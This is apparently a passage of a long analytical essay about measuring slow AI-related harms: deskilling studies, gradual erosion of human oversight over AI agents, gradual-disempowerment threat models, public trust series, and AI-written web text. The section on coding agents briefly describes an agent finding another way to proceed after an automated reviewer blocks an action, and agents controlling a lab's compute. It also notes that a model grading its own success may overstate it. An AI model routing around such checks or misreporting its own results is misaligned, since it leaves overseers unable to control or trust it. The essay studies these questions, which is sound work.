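Experiments can better separate the effect of AI from other changes, but most last less than an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot to some people, chosen at random, while they practiced fractions or reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

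| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, whose weaker members could get correct answers from the chatbot. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing people before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

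In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. This suggests that asking for hints is safer, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who said they had not used it evidently differed from the average participant, because they solved 89% of the problems while the control group, which also had no help, solved 77%.

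Participants also earned the same pay whatever they answered, so some may have known how to solve a problem but not bothered. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. That would be a shifting baseline formed within minutes, though the experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new skill. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had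 to fix them. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

Here too, the results varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the group without AI, and still finished quickly. The subgroups were tiny, and again people chose their own approach.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested different chatbot designs in a randomized trial with about 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students who practiced with a chatbot that gave direct answers scored 17% lower on a closed-book math test in the same 90-minute session, according to Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* says a version with guardrails intended to support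 learning largely avoided this harm, while Liu and colleagues call the improvement partial.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help instead. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could pay a few hundredths of a dollar to have the computer place one object correctly. Performance is the number of correctly placed objects per minute:

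| Group | Improvement from first to last phase |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 1.32 |

Everyone improved, so this is weaker learning, not lost skill. The difference between the cheap-AI and no-AI groups is also uncertain, because it passed only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took longer. The study is more useful for showing directly how assisted results mislead. When Wu and colleagues predicted each person's final unaided performance from the middle phase, they overestimated people who had used AI and underestimated those who had not.

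### What lasts for months

None of these experiments tested whether the effect lasted until the next day. A person who solves fewer fraction problems just after losing access to a chatbot may be annoyed or distracted, and may do as well as ever after a night's sleep. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect fades or accumulates.

The longest study of students suggests that the loss of skill accumulates. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months and compared how scores changed for students who started using AI and those who never did. About six months after students started, their homework scores were up 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were down 20%.

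The losses on the high school and college entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took about two years to reach 24% and 18%. A one-term trial would have missed most of the loss. About 80% of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such high marks, that they were probably having AI do it. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

These estimates need confirmation elsewhere. The students chose whether to use AI and reported from memory when they had begun, though their teachers told them to check the date they had registered. Students who had lost interest in school might have started using AI and also stopped studying. The researchers respond that only five students not using AI had a comparable fall in exam scores over six months. Because such falls were so rare among these students, a sudden loss of interest is a poor explanation,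 but an average fall of 20% is also very surprising. The two-year figures depend on students who had started by mid-2023, when few were using AI. The average loss on the entrance exams across all users was only about 7%.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a randomized comparison in a course on mathematical proofs, found a much smaller effect. 75 students got an AI chatbot and homework feedback earlier than 78 others. Their homework scores rose by 2.6 points, but on a midterm without AI they averaged 70.0, against 71.5 for the others, a difference that was not significant. The higher homework scores therefore came with no detectable gain or loss in learning.

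### Pilots, accountants and calculators

Worry about deskilling predates AI. In aviation, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots accustomed to automation had largely kept their hand-flying skills. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the pilots had more trouble keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A test of hand-flying alone could therefore miss the more serious loss.

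Accountants have lost skills by relying on ordinary software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose staff depended on an automated system for routine work. Neither they nor their managers recognized how much they had forgotten until the firm stopped using the system.

Calculators are the usual counterexample. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using them improved students' problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues take this as a reason not to assume that AI must do harm. But they point out that a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do the whole problem.

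### How to measure a slow loss

A good study measures each person's unaided work before they get the tool, often enough to show how much their results normally vary. It then tests them repeatedly without AI, both while they are using the tool for the rest of their work and after they have stopped. The Polish and Norwegian studies each did only one of these. The tests should come at random times, because people who know the date can practice beforehand, much as some US counties had cleaner air on days when monitors were running.

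The study also needs a comparison group. In a four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues, people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the experiment had no group working without AI over the same weeks. It is therefore hard to say whether AI caused the decline, since the participants could also have grown bored.

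Small losses require a great many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. Starting from the Polish rate of 28.4%, detecting a fall of 6 points takes about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after. A fall of 3 points takes about 3,400 in each period, and a fall of 1 point more than 31,000. A clinic losing a point a year could therefore compare one year with the next indefinitely and find nothing, although charts that add up small shortfalls make better use of the same data.

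By this formula, the Norwegian trial was too small to study its two groups of doctors separately. Its target was 688 colonoscopies per group in each phase, but detecting the 5-point change it was designed for takes about 1,370 per phase. It reached that number only by combining the groups. The formula also treats every examination as independent. If one doctor's results resemble each other, as they usually do, adding doctors helps more than adding patients per doctor.

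Finally, researchers should decide in advance how to handle people who drop out. In Norway, three of the seven less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. All three had started with below-average detection rates, so their near-absence raised the group's average. If each doctor had counted as much in the last phase as in the first, the group's final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below its starting rate, instead of 36.3%. The small numbers make that estimate unreliable, but it shows how a group can seem to improve when its weaker members do fewer examinations. The trial's statistical model, which accounted for differences between doctors, showed almost no change.

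The problem is worse when the participants change. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21, 36 and 23 people in three rounds over six months. Some participants left and others joined along the way, and there was no comparison group. They describe the work as an exploratory pilot that cannot establish causes.

### The shrinking no-AI group

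Comparison groups that work without AI are getting harder to find. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, began a new experiment on software developers' productivity in August 2025. It later judged the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks these refusals make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is. They could similarly distort a study of skills, because the people who refuse may be the ones who depend on AI most, and their losses would go unmeasured.

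Other participants agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group did so, and about 25% did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens. If a quarter of a control group uses AI and learns as little as the AI group does, a true gap of 16 points will look like 12.

In the Chinese county, the share of students using AI rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. Students who don't use it are still useful for comparison, but they are likely to become less typical as more of their peers adopt it.

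Researchers can partly get around this by randomizing when people get a tool instead of whether they get it, as in the proof course. Employers can also switch the tool off for a small random share of low-risk cases and compare the results with records from before they introduced it. Without such records, the baseline will come from people who have already used AI for years.

### Which skills are worth keeping

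Some skills are rightly abandoned. Few people need to work out square roots by hand, and maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that could go to learning a useful one. Even a real loss can be worth accepting. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8 points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If regular use also lowered doctors' detection rate by 6 points whenever the software was off, patients would still benefit on average as long as it was on for more than 43% of examinations. Mori questioned taking the 8-point gain at face value, as this calculation does.

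Average performance is a poor guide to which skills to keep when a tool tends to fail at the worst moments. A better test is what would happen if the tool failed or gave a wrong answer tomorrow. A skill is worth protecting if someone would need it immediately and couldn't relearn it in time, or if nobody could spot the tool's mistakes without it. By this test, pilots should keep practicing how to diagnose failures, while office workers can safely forget how to do sums that a second program can check.

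Shen and Tamkin applied similar reasoning when they designed their quiz. It tested whether people could read code, find its errors and understand the ideas behind it, which are the skills a person needs to supervise an AI that writes code. They left out writing code because a programmer can easily look up the syntax.

The test works less well for beginners, who may need a skill mainly to learn another one. Liu and colleagues argue this about fractions, which a calculator can handle but students have to understand before they can learn algebra. A school might reasonably let 17-year-olds use AI for the same exercises it asks 11-year-olds to do alone.

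## Human control handed to AI in small steps

People can keep the authority to overrule an AI system but gradually stop exercising it. A programmer might read every change an AI agent proposes in the first week, skim the changes by the third month, and let the agent work unattended by the end of the year. Each step may be reasonable given how well the last one went, and the programmer never makes a decision to give up control.

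### Four measures of control

Nobody can measure control directly, but an organization can track several parts of it:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of decisions a person reviews | Stays high if people approve without reading |
| How often the person overrules the system | Falls when the system improves, but also when people stop checking |
| Time spent on each review | Falls when reviewers become more skilled, but also when they become careless |
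| Whether the work could continue without the system | Can look fine on paper until someone switches the system off |

Measures of human control work better together. Suppose a bank says that a person reviews every loan decision its AI makes. If each loan officer handles 600 decisions in an eight-hour day, that leaves 48 seconds per decision, which is too short to read an application. If the bank has also dismissed most of its loan officers, it may be unable to suspend the system even after finding a fault.

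### Why institutions might stop needing people

The best-known argument that such small steps could add up to a catastrophe comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't require AI systems to seize power or a sudden jump in their abilities. It has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
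2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labor and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes losses in the others worse.
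6. If the systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, mainly from doing work that someone needs. If AI does that work instead, people lose their wages and their influence as buyers, and a strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software.

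A government that lives on taxes from AI profits would likewise have less reason to care what its citizens want. It could also use AI to shape culture and opinion, making it harder for citizens to organize. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and publicity to make further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues point to this feedback to answer the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it. Competition also discourages close human oversight, because firms that insist on it may lose business to firms that don't.

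The usual economic statistics might give no warning. GDP could grow quickly and people could become richer while they made a shrinking share of economic decisions. Labor's share of GDP would be a better indicator, and its long record provides a baseline. But it could also lag, since a company can let AI make its decisions for years while still paying people to carry them out.

The second premise is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen these systems run without human participation. Retired people are a possible counterexample to the third premise, since they do little paid work but still vote and receive government pensions. They may benefit from living among workers whom the state still needs, but their example still suggests that political rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least for a minority.

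### Harms that make each other worse

The fifth premise, that losses in one system worsen losses in another, can also apply to harms that have little to do with replacing workers. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and lower wages. Bales argues that AI will cause several such harms, that they will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

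The second claim is that the problems together cause much more harm than the sum of the harms each would cause alone. Suppose disinformation alone would do 3 units of harm and cyberattacks alone 4, but together they would do 15, because people who distrust official announcements don't follow instructions during an attack. An agency that had promised to act at 5 units, but assessed each problem separately, would act on neither.

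Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Bales assumes that people and human institutions still hold power, and that change is slow enough for them to follow. Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might reduce the same harms, such as improving defenses against cyberattacks. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the interactions would be harmful on balance.

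### Whether law and organizations will keep people in charge

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations. They predict that overseeing AI will become a growing share of people's jobs, and that people will move to other tasks as some are automated.

They base this partly on how slowly organizations adopt AI where mistakes are costly. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, adds to the delay. They also mention a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. That failure is a good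 reason for caution, but it also means that hospitals had adopted a tool that didn't work.

The main disagreement is about which pressure is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people involved to lose out to competitors, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and unreliable technology to hold back firms that remove them. Both could be right in different industries. A hospital is regulated and its mistakes can kill patients, but a company that lets an AI agent rewrite its website faces neither constraint.

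Legal responsibility is also weaker protection than it seems. The FAA remained responsible for certifying the 737 MAX even as it delegated most of the work to Boeing. Regulators limited automated trading after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence that regulators can respond to new dangers. But those limits followed a sudden shock, and a gradual loss of control might never produce a similar shock.

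### Personal decisions

Few employers or regulators oversee what people ask a chatbot about their relationships. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or take over decisions that depended on their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send Claude's answers nearly word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

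The most common severe risk, that a user would form false beliefs, appeared in only about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

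The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so calling a severe case moderate counted as agreement.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The researchers don't know why. The timing matched the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more favorably than the average conversation, so a company that relied on complaints would probably miss this harm, and one that trained its model on user ratings might make it worse.

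Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that taking advice from AI is often harmless. But in Kulveit's scenario, people could make every personal decision well and still lose influence because the economy no longer needed their work.

### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. It analyzed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically.

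| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method as users gain experience, from checking each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, gave less weight to the second trend, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

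The interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take over the next step. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. If their turns are also longer, they could interrupt more often per turn but no more often per hour.

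The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The automatic-approval figure of over 40% is for users with about 750 sessions, and the data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. A person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the study in February 2026. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before reaching that total, so the rise doesn't measure how much any one person's habits changed.

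Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

People are also handing some review to other AI systems. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has an automatic reviewer that examines actions its standing rules don't cover. The reviewer blocks about 4% of these actions and sends an explanation to the agent, which can often find another way to proceed. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Judging whether people still control such an agent requires knowing how often the reviewer approves actions a person would have stopped.

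AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found that people remained involved in AI research and that AI had not significantly accelerated it overall. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the lab's Gemini models, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

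The 88% figure is a useful baseline, but "steer or contribute" could cover anything from rewriting the code to typing a short instruction. The figure also covers only code changes. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. The lab has not said how large that part is. The agents could take over more of these decisions without changing the 88% figure.

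### Telling earned trust from misplaced trust

People approve about 93% of agents' permission requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. If that rose to 96.5% a year later, the agents might have improved, or their users might have stopped paying attention.

Let *e* be the share of requests that a person ought to refuse, and *c* the share of those that the person catches. If people never refuse a good request, then

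refused = *ec*  and  missed = *e*(1 − *c*)

The same fall in refusals can then hide very different numbers of mistakes:

| | Bad requests | Caught | Refused | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 70% | 7% | 3% |
| Later, if the agent improved | 5% | 70% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Later, if users stopped checking | 10% | 35% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

According to Anthropic's records, the average number of times its staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that both it and the staff overlooked would have counted as a success, and the higher success rate may overstate how much trust Claude had earned.

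The most informative test would be for a company to secretly insert harmless mistakes into an agent's work at random and record which ones the user stops, and when. If users refuse fewer real requests because the agent has earned their trust, they will still catch about the same share of planted mistakes as before. If they have stopped paying attention, they will catch a smaller share. If they have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole, they will let more planted mistakes through at first but still stop them before real mistakes of the same kind would have done damage.

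Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60% takes about 350 planted errors in each period, according to the sample-size formula used for the colonoscopy studies. A large software company could plant that many, but a small one probably couldn't. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real ones, which change as the agent improves. An easier check is to have independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved work, though they may overlook the same mistakes as the original reviewers.

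Such tests would also help settle an argument about regulation. Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit commercially from fewer interruptions, but it has a point, because a user who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day may not be reading the requests. A regulator could instead require a minimum catch rate and let companies decide how to achieve it.

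High catch rates would not address the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people lose influence because AI does the work well. On their account, earned trust can speed up the loss. A company worried about this would also need to know whether it could still do without the AI. The most direct test is to turn the system off for a day and see which work stops.

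## Trust and the quality of information

Researchers who suspect that AI is lowering public trust, or the quality of what people read, have to rely on surveys and samples of text. They can't switch off AI for a whole society, as a company can switch off a system for a day to see which work stops. To be useful, a series of measurements should start well before generative AI and use the same definitions throughout. Researchers also need to separate AI's effect from other causes, which is usually the hardest part.

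### How much trust fell before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In three long American series, nearly all of the decline came earlier:

| Share of Americans who trust | Early level | Last reading before ChatGPT | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The news media | 68–72% (1970s) | 34% (2022) | 33% (2026) |
| Major institutions, on average | 48% (1979) | 27% (2022) | 27% (2026) |
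| Most other people | 46% (1972) | 34% (2018) | 34% (2023–24) |

The media question is about newspapers, television and radio, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* Many people now get their news from social media and chatbots, so the series covers less of what they read and watch than it once did. The 2022 figure comes from Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low*.

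AI's apparent effect on media trust can depend on which year is measured. Media trust fell from 53% in 1997 to 34% in 2022, or about 0.8 points a year. If that trend had continued, trust would have been about 32% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. It was actually 28% in 2025, a 4-point shortfall that could easily have been blamed on AI, and 33% in 2026, 2 points above the trend.

Politics explains the rebound better than AI does, because a technology that both parties use is unlikely to cause swings in opposite directions. Republicans' trust in the media jumped from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats' slipped from 51% to 50% (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). Trust in information from federal agencies swung even more. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats (AP-NORC,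 2026).

Trust in the media has also come to differ by age. In the early 2000s, just over half of Americans in every age group trusted the media. In 2023–2025, 43% of those aged 65 and over did, compared with at most 28% of any younger group. If nobody changes their mind, average trust will still fall as older people die.

Confidence in institutions fell in several steep drops, "not gradually", according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026). Gallup links the drops to recessions, the Iraq War, clergy abuse scandals and a backlash against COVID-19 policies, among other causes. Confidence usually recovered after each drop, but rarely to its previous high. The 1979 figure comes from a Gallup statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023).

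AI is a more plausible partial cause of the fall in confidence in large technology companies, from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026. But half of that decline had happened by mid-2023, and people have many other reasons to dislike these companies.

Other measures of trust in the United States are also low. Trust in the federal government's handling of domestic and international problems reached a record low in October 2026, according to *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026). *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 51% of Americans trust their fellow citizens' democratic judgment, a figure that has been below 60% since 2018.

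The wording of a survey question can affect measured trust in other people more than decades of change do. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, found that 34% of adults said "most people can be trusted" in 2018, and Pew Research Center (2025) got the same figure in a 2023–24 poll. But in two 2018 polls, Pew got 57% and 52% with a different question, which offered "most people can't be trusted" as the alternative (Pew Research Center, 2026). The General Social Survey's alternative, "you can't be too careful", is easier to agree with. Combining the two series could therefore show a false collapse or recovery in trust.

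On Pew's second question, the figure also fell, from 55% in February 2025 to 46% in November, the lowest of its six readings. The fall deserves watching, but six readings are too few to show how much the answers normally vary. In Australia, trust in other people reached its lowest level this decade in June 2026, according to the Australian National University's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026). That comparison starts in 2020, so it reveals little about the longer trend before generative AI.

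Generative AI came too late to have caused the earlier declines, but it may have affected trust since then, for example by preventing a recovery. A loss of trust is also not always a harm, because people who become more suspicious of an unreliable source are better informed than before.

### The illusion of moral decline

Asking people whether things have got worse is a poor substitute for asking them every year how things are now. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) compared the two methods. They collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined. Surveys in dozens of other countries gave similar results.

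Mastroianni and Gilbert then collected 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. About 4.5 million Americans had answered them between 1965 and 2020. If morality had declined for decades, the answers should have become steadily worse, but they barely changed. The year of the survey explained less than 1% of the variation in answers.

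The researchers propose that people hear mostly about others' bad behavior, which makes the present look bad, and that their own bad memories lose emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. As this account predicts, people perceived less decline, no decline or an improvement when they were asked about those they knew well, or about the time before they were born.

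A shifting baseline could also keep the answers flat. If everyone became slightly ruder, people might expect less courtesy and still say that others had treated them with respect. Questions about specific events, such as being mugged, are less affected by this. A flat average across 107 questions also doesn't rule out real declines on individual questions. The 12-point fall in trust in other people came from repeated questions about the present, so this particular illusion can't explain it.

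### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of AI text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web, taken by the Common Crawl foundation between January 2019 and August 2026. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

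AI text was most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other domains linked to them and how important those domains were. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which includes sites for dog walkers and hair salons, and on 11.6% in the highest. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The pages people read may therefore be less likely to contain AI text than the average page on the web.

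The researchers used two detectors of AI writing. The open version of Pangram is a language model trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because AI text tends to be more predictable. Both make many mistakes. On benchmark tests, the open version of Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

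It also flags human writing. The researchers set it to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but on real pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text to find, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Website templates may have triggered many of these false positives. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

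flagged share = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*  and  *p* = (flagged share − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Putting the study's estimates into this formula, with *s* at 72.5% for both groups, shows how much the correction matters:

| | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated true share with AI text | 32.8% | 20.2% |
| False-positive rate | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| Share the detector would flag | 27% | 37% |
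| Share of flags that are wrong | 11% | 61% |

The raw flags put the two groups in the wrong order. A researcher who trusted the 1% benchmark rate would conclude that about half of bilingual pages contained AI text, rather than a fifth. Visokay and colleagues' full model makes this kind of correction separately for different types of pages and combines both detectors.

The method depends on a fixed baseline, the 30 snapshots from before 2022. To check that the open detector's flags in those snapshots were mistakes, the researchers ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

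The share of AI text that the detectors miss is harder to estimate. Much of the labeled AI text came from models released around 2023, and text from newer models may be harder to detect. The two detectors also tend to miss the same AI texts, which biases the estimate downwards. If detection gets worse and nobody notices, the measured share of AI text could level off while the true share keeps rising.

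The AI share of new pages can hold steady while the share of all existing pages keeps rising. Graphite, a marketing firm, found that the AI share of new English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues. If half of new pages contain AI text but only a fifth of existing ones do, the overall share will keep rising towards a half. Changes therefore show up earlier in the share of new pages.

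Neither figure measures quality. A hair salon's website with grammar corrected by a chatbot counts the same as a site full of invented medical advice.

### Readers, Wikipedia and new models

Suspicion of AI text can do harm even when it is wrong. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate whether or not they were true. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

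Wikipedia matters more than an ordinary website because so many people and AI developers rely on it. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) found that detectors set to flag 1% of older articles as AI-generated flagged over 5% of new English articles from August 2024. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many were self-promotional. However, the study looked at new articles, and most of what people read on Wikipedia is older.

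A loss of readers could harm Wikipedia more slowly, since its volunteer editors start out as readers. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen about 8% in a year, and attributed the decline to generative AI and social media. The foundation had just improved its method for spotting bots and reclassified some earlier traffic that had looked human. Without that revision, the figures would have shown a misleading rise.

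AI text might also damage future models trained on it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that they got worse and lost rare features of the original data. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to *n* random examples drawn from the previous model's curve. On average, the variance left after *g* generations is

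original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*g*

With 100 examples, each generation loses only 1% of the variance, but after 100 generations 37% remains. The loss is a creeping harm if each developer compares a new model only with the previous one.

Model collapse is also fairly easy to prevent in theory. If 10 of the 100 examples in each generation come from the original data, the loss levels off at about 5%. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding AI text to the human text, instead of replacing the human text, avoided collapse. A web that is 24% AI text is therefore not enough to make new models collapse, especially since developers can filter their data and keep older archives.

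### Which series could serve as indicators

The Common Crawl estimate could be used now to track how much AI text the web contains. It has a fixed baseline and known weaknesses. To keep it reliable, researchers should have the latest models write new test pages every year and measure how many the detectors catch. But the estimate would be a poor trigger for restricting AI text, because much of that text may be harmless.

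Gallup's media and institution series and the General Social Survey question could serve as indicators of trust, provided that analysts report results separately by party where politics drives the answers. These indicators couldn't justify action against AI in particular. To justify that, researchers would need to compare similar people or places that adopted AI at different times, or randomize who uses it.

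AP-NORC asked whether it is easy to know if information is true, which is closer to the concern about AI. In 2026, 37% said yes, little changed from 2024, while daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11%. But the comparison starts after ChatGPT's release, and people may misjudge how well they can tell what is true.

None of these series measures whether information is accurate. Researchers could still build one that does, because Common Crawl has kept the old pages. They could have fact-checkers assess claims from a random sample of pages from each year since 2019, without telling the checkers which year a page came from. The pages from before 2022 would supply the baseline that nobody recorded at the time.

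## Choosing a fixed point of comparison

Fisheries scientists have long had to rebuild baselines that nobody recorded at the time. In *The importance of historical baselines to fisheries management*, Poulsen, Cooper and colleagues write that most fish stock assessments use only about 30 to 40 years of data, although people have fished many of the same waters for centuries. A target based on such short records can start from a depleted stock, much as the Dogger Bank's conservation targets did.

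### Rebuilding the past

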